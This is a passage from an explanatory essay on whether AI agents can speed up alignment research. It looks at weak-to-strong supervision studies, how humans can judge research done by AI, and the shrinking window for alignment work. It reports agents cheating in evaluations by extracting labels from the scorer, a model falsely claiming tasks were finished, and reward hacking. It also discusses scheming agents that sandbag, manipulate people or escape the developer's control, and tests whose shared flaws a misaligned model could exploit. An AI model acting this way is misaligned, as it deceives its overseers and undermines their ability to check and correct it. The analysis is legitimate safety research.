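This is the strongest sign so far that automated alignment research could help with a leading model, because the agent nearly matched a real company's result. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score, while Anthropic presumably had many aims in training besides fixing these ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the result does not apply directly to alignment overall. They also did not test whether such gains survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that companies use to make models more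 capable.

### Learning from a worse teacher

Sonnet 5 could rely on Petri to evaluate its work, but people who supervise systems far more capable than themselves may not have such a good way to evaluate those systems. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model supervise a stronger one in place of people.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a student model on a weaker teacher model's labels so that the student would outperform the teacher. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Many of the teacher's labels were wrong. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

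The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75, and one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Model use and training for the agents cost about $18,000.

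These figures don't provide a speed-up, because the researchers never reached 0.97 and nobody knows how long they would have needed. The agents also had a head start, since they could use the researchers' code for the existing methods. They worked for 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days.

People also contributed by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but fell well short of 0.97. In the August study, giving the five agents different human ideas made no difference, so the value of such guidance seems to depend on the problem.

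### Outside the original setting

To check whether the agents' methods depended on peculiarities of one dataset, Wen and colleagues tried two methods from the chat task on judging mathematical answers and computer code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

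The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, within the range of random variation. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the model's judgements was too simple. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about what agents could achieve at that scale, but it leaves the 0.97 result without any demonstrated benefit to a commercial model.

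The Sonnet 5 test went better, perhaps because the agent searched for solutions on the model it was trying to improve. Wen and colleagues had to carry over an idea from a much smaller model, and they warn that such ideas often exploit features of the original models and data. Searching directly on large models would avoid this problem, but each attempt would use more compute, so alignment research would lose some of the advantage it gets from needing less compute than capabilities research.

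The agents in this study also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, bypassing the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

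Even without cheating, the agents could check their score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the final test into practice material, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data.

Checking agents' work can cancel much of the gain from automation, but in this study the researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and verifying the solutions took far less time than thinking of them would have. They expect checking to become harder if people keep rewarding agents only for results, because the agents may come to produce ideas that people find hard to follow.

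### Do safety researchers use AI less?

Alignment research could fall behind even on tasks that AI does well, if safety researchers were slower to adopt it or had less compute to run it. There is little public evidence on either point. The most useful evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that introduced the R&D Automation Index.

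Anthropic examined its use of compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI agents. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

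Safety researchers at Anthropic appear to use agents more than their colleagues do. Safety work takes 6% of all research compute but 12% of the research compute that agents drive. If agents drive a fraction *a* of all research compute, they drive 0.12*a*/0.06 = 2*a* of the compute in safety work and 0.88*a*/0.94, or about 0.94*a*, of the compute in other research. The share that agents drive is therefore about 2.1 times as large in safety work as in other research, whatever the value of *a*.

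But the difference could arise even if safety researchers use agents no more than anyone else. Suppose Anthropic uses 100 units of compute for ordinary experiments, 12 of them for safety, and safety researchers hand the same proportion of their experiments to agents as other researchers do. Safety then has 12% of the agent-driven compute. If Anthropic uses another 100 units for large training runs that people direct, all of them for capabilities, safety's share of total compute is 12 out of 200, or 6%. Both percentages match Anthropic's figures.

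The figures are evidence against one simple explanation for a lag, that safety researchers at Anthropic have failed to take up AI agents or can't get compute to run them. They don't measure how useful the agents were. They also cover only one week at a company that puts unusual emphasis on safety, and they depend on how Anthropic classified the work. When compute served safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company therefore considers its safety figures conservative.

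A 6% share of the compute doesn't mean a 6% share of the effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. For example, at half an hour each, the 1,601 attempts in the August study would have taken about 800 processor-hours of training, which a cluster of a thousand processors could supply in less than an hour.

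Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. Unlike a single week of data, a series could show whether safety's share falls as agents do more of the research. It still wouldn't measure how quickly researchers solve alignment problems.

### Which alignment work do the studies cover?

In both studies, people had already described the problem and chosen a measure, and agents searched for methods that scored better on it. Carlsmith calls this part of alignment research "number-go-up" work. Agents can now produce results on such work that compete with those of experienced researchers, at a much lower cost. This fits Cotton-Barratt's view that any lag is more likely to arise in deciding what to measure.

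Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not as neat. The original title of its August study claimed that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. In the current version, Chen and colleagues dropped that word and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They deliberately left out tasks that people find hard to supervise, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the most dangerous to automate.

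How much automation could speed up alignment research as a whole depends on what share of the field is this kind of work, which nobody has measured. If the share were a fifth, Amdahl's law implies that the field would be only 1.25 times as fast even if agents did that work instantly. The speedup could be larger if agents also helped human researchers with the remaining work, but neither study tested that.

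Even on measurable failures, the agents may not keep up this pace. They were able to make about 150 attempts in two days because each needed only half an hour of training and a quick test. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

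## Can people tell whether automated alignment research is right?

In Anthropic's two studies, people chose how to score the agents' work before it began and could check the winning methods afterwards. Much of alignment research has no score that people trust. If agents take over that work too, they could produce far more results, but the field would advance faster only if people could tell which results were right.

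Suppose a group of human researchers produces 20 results a year, four of them wrong. Reviewers catch three of the four, so the group relies on 17 results, one of them wrong. Agents then raise the output to 200 results a year with the same error rate, so 40 are wrong, and the hurried reviewers catch only half of these. The group now relies on 180 results, 20 of them wrong. It has ten times as many correct results as before, but it doesn't know which ones they are. If a conclusion depends on five accepted results picked at random, the chance that all five are right falls from 71% to 55%.

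Researchers may also build on a mistake for years. Transformer gives an example from medicine, where a 2006 paper helped establish the theory that a form of the protein amyloid beta causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but the theory guided research for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. Biology experiments are slow, which limits how far the field can go in a wrong direction in a year, but automated AI research could go as far in months.

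### How each generation helps to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which developers use each generation of AI agents to help align the next. People and copies of Agent 0 develop alignment methods for Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether the methods worked. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps align Agent 2 in the same way. People hand over more of the research to the agents each time. The plan assumes that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Its supporters hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older agent can still help align the newer one.

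At every step, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. This could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. A developer might even form it implicitly, by surveying its research staff.

The developer wants the assessment to show a low risk, but also needs the estimate to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred agents with an estimated risk of 1% would turn out to be scheming. A calibrated assessment that shows a high risk is still useful, because the developer can decide not to deploy the agent. An assessment that wrongly shows a low risk could lead the developer to deploy a scheming agent.

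If Agent 1 will also do alignment research, the developer has to ask whether people can judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. Even if Agent 1 isn't scheming, it could produce work that nobody can evaluate.

The plan also depends on many assessments in a row. If each had a 2% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. After the first mistake, a scheming agent would help write the next assessment, so people could not count on later assessments to reveal the problem.

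Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a case in which no agent is sabotaging anything and the evidence for safety looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. In the first, Agent 0 was scheming from the start and sabotaged the research. An agent that merely cheats on a test now and then would not count as a schemer on their definition. In the second, people and agents found no way to align the next agent, but then they would know that they had failed.

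### Errors in single results and in their combination

Since nobody can safely give a powerful agent a real chance to cause a disaster, researchers rely on proxies. They can run honesty tests, look for signals inside the model, or study "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. Then they have to judge what the results imply about the next agent.

That judgement can be wrong even when the measurement is correct. Suppose an agent finds that a training method removes deception from a model organism, and concludes that the method would also work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. That conclusion may be false even if the experiment was flawless. Bowkis and colleagues call a mistake in a single piece of research an output-level failure.

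They call the other kind an aggregation-level failure. Here, each result and its stated uncertainty are correct, but the developer combines the results wrongly. The most likely mistake is to treat results as independent when they could all be wrong for the same reason.

In the early stages of automation, people still make the most important judgements. They decide whether a finding holds outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or has only learned to score well, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Anthropic's two studies belong to this stage. Later, agents would invent new metrics and lines of research and draft the safety assessments, while people would act more like a funding body reviewing its grant holders' work.

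An agent that designs a bad metric can do more damage than one that reports a bad result, because every later project that optimises for the metric inherits its flaw. In the weak-to-strong study, agents raised "performance gap recovered", a metric that people had devised. If an agent had devised it, a subtle flaw might have been harder to notice.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that mistakes in research done by AI will be harder to find.

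Optimisation pressure can make an agent's errors harder to detect. When developers train an agent on human approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers are bad at spotting. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning teaches models not to point out problems in their own work, since doing so would lower their reward. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told the magazine that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

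Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read that name. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might not think to look. The wording of a test might also reveal where it came from, even if a human reader noticed nothing, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues.

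Copies of one model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. Agreement among ten copies may therefore be weaker evidence that a conclusion is right than agreement among ten human teams, which have different backgrounds and habits.

The amount of research also makes it harder to check. Reviewers with many more AI-made papers to read will have less time for each, and they also need to notice connections between papers. Ten results form 45 pairs that might share a hidden flaw, and a thousand results form almost half a million.

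Finally, people might be unable to follow the arguments, however long they had to review them. A method for aligning a superintelligence could depend on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could read.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already make persuasive errors, citing convincing but false mathematical proofs, exaggerated claims about unfinished work, and reward hacking. This behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

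These errors show that agents can produce work that looks better than it is, but somebody caught all of them, so they can't show how many errors people have missed. They also don't show that human errors are easier to find, because testing that would require reviewers to check human and AI research under the same conditions. The five reasons apply at different times. An agent could leak the purpose of a test today, while arguments beyond human understanding are a concern for much more capable systems.

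People may be able to find some AI errors easily by asking the model about its work. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems the model had not mentioned, which it identified immediately when asked directly. Developers could catch many mistakes with little effort by having a second AI system review the work of the first. But if both systems come from the same model, they may miss the same problems.

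### Five tests with one shared flaw

A small calculation shows how much a shared mistake can matter. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and researchers give it five tests. An aligned model passes each test with probability 0.8, and a misaligned one with probability 0.2. The model passes all five.

If the tests are independent, an aligned model would pass them all with probability 0.8^5 = 0.328, and a misaligned one with probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032. The chance that this model is misaligned is then

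0.00032 / (0.328 + 0.00032) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a misaligned model pass them as easily as an aligned one. Perhaps they all have the same format, and the model can recognise it. A misaligned model now passes all five with probability

0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.328 ≈ 0.033,

and the chance that this model is misaligned is 0.033 / (0.328 + 0.033), or about 9%. The risk is over ninety times as high, although the model's test results are exactly the same.

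| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if the tests are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

If the tests might share a flaw, ten are hardly better than five, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the flaw. If the chance of a flaw is *q*, more tests of the same kind can never bring the risk below *q*/(1 + *q*), which is 9.1% when *q* is 10%. Adding one otherwise similar test that did not share the flaw would reduce the risk from 9.2% to about 2.5%. Lowering *q* to 1% instead would reduce the risk to about 1.1%.

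A developer learns much more from a different kind of test than from more tests of the same kind. Agents can produce tests of a familiar kind very quickly, which would look like a large speed-up in alignment research but would barely change what the developer knows about the next system.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical set of ten papers, each of which gives evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they might all assume the "persona selection model", one theory of what drives a language model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong together, and the risk is much higher than it seemed.

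Such a dependence can come from agents' shared training, reviewers' common biases, or a field's standard methods and concepts. Some dependences are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing two determines the third. Similarly, a reviewer who compares papers only in pairs can miss a dependence among the whole set.

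The assumptions that papers depend on can also suddenly stop being true. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence what it learns in training, which researchers call gradient hacking. If the next model can do this, all of those papers become unreliable at once.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few decisive results. But if an agent chose those results from thousands of papers, people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which ones mattered. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. These would help with the dependencies that somebody has thought to include. In the example of the five tests, the developer gets the right answer only if it suspects the shared flaw and gives it a reasonable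 probability.

One reader commented on Bowkis and colleagues' online summary, objecting that they treat research as an engineering problem and leave out theories of how science works. The reader asked how their model would handle chance discoveries, ideas from outside the field, and a world with several competing powers. These could make the problem less severe, since researchers who start from different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. Those differences would help less if the researchers all used agents built on the same few AI models.

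### Training agents for work that people judge badly

Where people's judgement is systematically wrong, developers could improve it somewhat by choosing reviewers carefully, having agents point out their most important decisions, or organising structured discussions among experts. Bowkis and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough and consider two other remedies.

Developers could train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill generalises to the harder one. For example, they may want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. It is hard to judge whether such an experiment is good, but easy to check whether an agent has correctly predicted the results of existing honesty tests. Learning to make those predictions might teach the agent what drives a model's behaviour, which could help it design better experiments.

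However, the agent would learn only how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, it could predict every result and still design poor experiments. To find out whether the skill had carried over, the developers would have to judge the new experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the outcome or a better way to judge the harder task.

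Scalable oversight is meant to provide that better way, and it can do so by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, a person might need to judge only the step on which the disagreement depends.

Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in this approach. Some of the smaller questions would still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the next agent. Experts may also disagree about such questions, whereas existing methods assume that one person can answer each question clearly and correctly. Breaking up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

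The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so the conclusion holds if every step does. In a safety assessment, however, each answer is a probability, and the answers depend on one another. People could judge each of the five tests in the example correctly and still arrive at a risk of 0.1% instead of 9% if they combined the results incorrectly.

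### Judging the researcher as well as the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he sets a lower standard. To count as an alignment MVP, the agents would only have to match top human experts, whose work people already evaluate, rather than produce superhuman research that nobody can follow. Anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve alignment unaided must also believe they could recognise a solution if they found one.

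He adds, however, that people who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may lack that assurance about an AI system, and would then have to check the work itself more strictly. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing research is good, so they would have to decide whose idea of a top expert the agents should match.

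He explains what kind of assurance is missing by separating judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who understands the physics could check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while one who doesn't might rely on the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but also because few people could invent it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent it more easily.

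Judging an AI researcher's process means predicting how the agent will behave on work that people can't check. Developers could train an agent on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people could still check. If it did well, they would have some evidence of how it would do on even harder problems. They could also look inside the model. If they could tell that the agent was trying its best to do good research, they would have a reason to trust results they couldn't verify.

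This reduces one of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because an agent that tries to be right is less likely to produce work that only looks right. But such an agent can still be wrong, and ten of them would still mislead the developer if they all relied on the same false theory.

Evidence about the process is also scarce. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model was aligned enough to do alignment research independently, and of no agreement on what would be good enough.

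Carlsmith expects automation to help with this. Once agents are good at empirical alignment research, developers could use large numbers of them to test methods of judging other alignment research. For example, they could take a recent string theory result that an AI system had not seen in training, and have physicists from other specialities try to reproduce it using the system and an oversight method. Success would be evidence that the method lets people get correct answers in a field they can't evaluate themselves.

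Philosophy and forecasting have fewer known answers, but researchers could still run some experiments. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether an oversight method helps readers find them. They could also ask AI systems to forecast events that happened after their training data ended.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar work, including an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This could give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the first team hides 50 errors and the second finds 40 of them, or 80%. If the second team also finds 20 real errors, there were probably about 25 in total, so about five remain.

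That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If training has removed the errors that reviewers usually catch, the real ones will be harder to find and more than five will remain. So a poor score on planted errors would be strong evidence that a method of review doesn't work, but a good score would be weaker evidence that it does.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith mainly asks whether people can get useful research from the first agents that match human experts. Bowkis and colleagues follow the plan through many later generations, in which agents write more of the safety assessments. Both accept that a developer would have to combine many kinds of evidence before trusting even the first agents. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to do this without much AI help, while Bowkis and colleagues think that even then a shared mistake could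 go unnoticed.

### If the agents might be scheming

So far, the mistakes have been unintentional. A scheming agent could introduce errors deliberately and choose the ones people were least likely to find. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that catches ordinary bugs may miss one the employee has tried to hide. Physicists and biologists have rarely had to correct mistakes while many of their colleagues were sabotaging the work.

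Scheming would also weaken the evidence about the process. An agent could do honest work on the problems people could check and sabotage only the others, so a good record on the problems people could check would prove little. Developers would have to rely much more on checking the research itself, so Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting useful experiments from agents that might be scheming than useful conceptual work.

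Even perfect checking would not be enough, because a scheming agent could withhold its best ideas (known as sandbagging). It might also try to manipulate the people it worked with or copy itself out of the developer's control.

Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe alignment research despite this. The earliest capable research agents might not be schemers, developers might detect and prevent scheming, or developers might restrict scheming agents tightly enough to get useful work from them anyway. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only until developers could rule out scheming in later agents. In April 2025, he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming and that early research agents might resemble them. Others have told him that any AI system capable of serious science would scheme by default. He replies that a field can have a long-term goal without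 every agent in it having one, since each could work on a limited task.

Scheming would also make it harder to compare alignment research with capabilities research. If the agents worked hard in one field and held back in the other, the two could speed up by very different amounts even if they were equally easy to automate. A developer that saw good results in capabilities research and poor ones in alignment research might conclude that alignment was simply the harder problem.

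## How does faster AI progress change the time left for alignment?

Checking automated research takes time, and faster capabilities research could leave less of it. The most important window starts when AI can do useful alignment research and ends when AI is so capable that an alignment failure could be irreversible. During this window, a developer that finds its system misaligned can go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen argues that a misaligned, strongly superhuman system might be able to prevent all three.

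### A simple model of the window

Suppose the window would last *D* months if capabilities research continued at its old pace. If AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor *c* and alignment research by a factor *a*, the window lasts *D*/*c* months. In that time, alignment researchers do

*aD*/*c*

months' worth of work at their old pace. The table shows some illustrative cases with *D* = 24:

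| Capabilities speed-up (*c*) | Alignment speed-up (*a*) | Length of window in months | Months' worth of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 20 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

With *c* = 2 and *a* = 1.5, alignment researchers work faster but get less done in the time left than they would without automation. They get more done only if *a* exceeds *c*. METR's estimate for Anthropic would put *c* at about 1.9, counting all causes of faster progress, but nobody has a comparable estimate of *a*.

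This rule is for choosing between automating both fields and automating neither. An alignment team usually can't make that choice, because companies will automate capabilities research whatever the team does. If *c* will be 2 anyway, raising *a* from 1 to 1.5 adds six months' worth of alignment work. The rule matters more to people whose work speeds up both fields. Suppose a new research tool raises *a* from 1.5 to 1.8 but also raises *c* from 2 to 2.5. The tool does slight harm, because it reduces the alignment work that fits in the window from 18 months' worth to 17.3.

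### If the pace keeps rising

So far, *c* has been held constant throughout the window, but each new model may speed up research more than the last. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that METR thinks Anthropic's pace could by default accelerate further. The pace may also become harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

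Suppose *c* starts at 2 and doubles every *τ* months. The window closes when capabilities research has made *D* months' worth of progress, which takes

*T* = *τ* log₂(1 + *D* ln 2 / (2*τ*))

months. With *D* = 24, this gives:

| *c* doubles every | Length of window in months | *c* at the end | Average *a* needed to match no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 months | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
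| 6 months | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 5.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

A steady threefold speed-up in alignment research is enough if *c* doubles every year, but not if it doubles every six months. Alignment researchers would therefore need a speed-up that also grows. If *a* always stayed at 1.5 times *c*, they could do 36 months' worth of work before the window closed, however quickly that happened.

A rising *c* also makes a large *D* less reassuring. If *D* were ten years instead of two, a constant *c* of 2 would leave a window of 60 months. If *c* started at 2 and doubled every six months, the window would be about 18 months, only 2.4 times as long as with a *D* of two years.

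### Work that has to be done in sequence

The model treats twelve people working for a month as equivalent to one person working for a year. Nate Soares, whose argument about calendar time came up in the early debate over OpenAI's plan, thinks some alignment research can't be divided like that.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. But suppose some research completes all 900 parallel years and also brings human-level AI two years closer. Only 24 years remain, so nobody can finish the 25-year pieces.

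Soares expects observing how AI systems behave to be easier to divide among researchers than developing a theory of how minds work. He argues that researchers in mathematics and physics have often built a field on slightly wrong concepts, and that only a later generation, trained in that field, has found better ones. If alignment needed several such rounds, suddenly adding many researchers would not be enough. But he gives no evidence that any piece of alignment research would take 25 years, and people who expect ordinary experiments to solve most of the problem would estimate much less time.

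AI could shorten a sequence of steps by thinking faster. In 2023, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a rough estimate of how much. He assumed that a model produces 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and that ten consecutive tokens achieve as much as one second of a person's thinking. Such a model would think five times as fast as a person. It would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it would do 15 months of a person's sequential work in a month. At that rate, Soares's 25-year pieces would take 20 months. Lermen estimates that a leading model on recent hardware produces about 1,000 tokens a second, which on the same assumptions would cut this to one month.

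The weak point of the 2023 estimate is the number of tokens, which was more or less made up. Even if that number is right, faster thinking doesn't shorten the time people need to understand a new idea or the time a long experiment takes to run. If these accounted for only a tenth of a 25-year piece of work, they would still take 30 months, far more than the 12-month window in the first example.

People would also have much more to understand. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. For any work that people must do without AI help, *a* is 1, and they can do only *D*/*c* months' worth of it in the window.

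### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Whether *c* keeps rising depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Lermen starts from a simple equation in which an automated researcher's capability *C* improves in proportion to its current level:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*.

Capability then grows exponentially. But the inputs to AI progress were already growing exponentially. Lermen cites estimates that computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. Together, these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months. Exponential growth in capability could therefore just continue the old pace. For *c* to keep rising, capability's doubling time has to keep getting shorter.

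*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "hyperbolic growth" for one version of this. If the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 36 months instead of 80, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 40 months. Real systems run into limits well before that, so Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually, but nobody knows where that would happen for automated AI research.

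Cunningham and colleagues work out when an acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that it would continue even if a company's staff and compute stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms again. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

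They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the effect of compute on Epoch's capabilities index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

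Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. In September 2026, they concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

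This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With inputs still tripling, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. But inputs may be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs grew tenfold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the return would fall and the threshold would rise to about 32%. In a note on the paper for METR, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose".

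### What the later evidence changes

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than two months later. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute and staff were still growing. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own can speed up progress while those inputs grow.

The assessment does make a fourfold gain in productivity look less exaggerated. By Cotra's calculation, doubling the pace requires four to nine times as much labour. On her assumptions about compute, even a ninefold gain only triples the research effort. Spread over 16 points, that is about 7% per point, still below the original threshold. The newest models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the figure. But an average over nearly two years could hide a much stronger effect from the latest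 models.

Cotra finds the evidence more alarming. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but he adds that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck.

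One observed doubling can't show whether the acceleration compounds, which is what Cunningham and colleagues were trying to estimate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) says that for this to happen, each generation of AI must improve the next by more than the previous generation did, without human input. Anthropic's models still rely on people to direct most of the research, so they haven't yet been tested this way.

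Acceleration might also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely, at least at first, in "narrow" capabilities such as software and mathematics, where results are easy to verify, than in "broad" ones. That could leave more time for alignment if AI needs broad abilities to cause an irreversible disaster. But a narrow acceleration might raise *c* much more than *a*. It could also make AI systems better at hacking before they become much better at judging evidence about safety.

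### Would the help arrive too late?

The Open Philanthropy researcher who estimated thinking speeds also argued that once AI can more than triple the speed of alignment research, superintelligence will be only months or years away. If so, alignment researchers would get the most useful AI help only shortly before superintelligence arrives.

He assumes that AI will become useful for alignment and capabilities research at about the same time. This is plausible for experiments, which need much the same skills in both fields. Amdahl's law gives some further support. To speed up alignment research overall by more than threefold, AI must automate more than two thirds of the work, unless it also makes the remaining work faster. If less than two thirds of alignment research is crisp, AI would have to do some of the fuzzy work. By then it would probably have automated most of the crisp work in capabilities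 research, so *c* could be well above 3.

The argument also depends on an assumption about *D*. If alignment and capabilities research both sped up threefold, a *D* of two years would leave eight months, while a *D* of fifteen years would leave five years. "Months or years" covers both cases, but they call for very different plans. With five years, researchers could study several generations of AI systems and correct their methods between generations, but with eight months they might have to rely on methods they already had at the start.

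One reader of his essay was more hopeful about a fast takeoff, arguing that if developers built AI systems to learn what people value and act on it, the systems would have good reason to improve their understanding of those values. More capable AI would then also do more alignment work. But developers would first have to reliably give the systems that goal, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

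### Reasons to expect enough time

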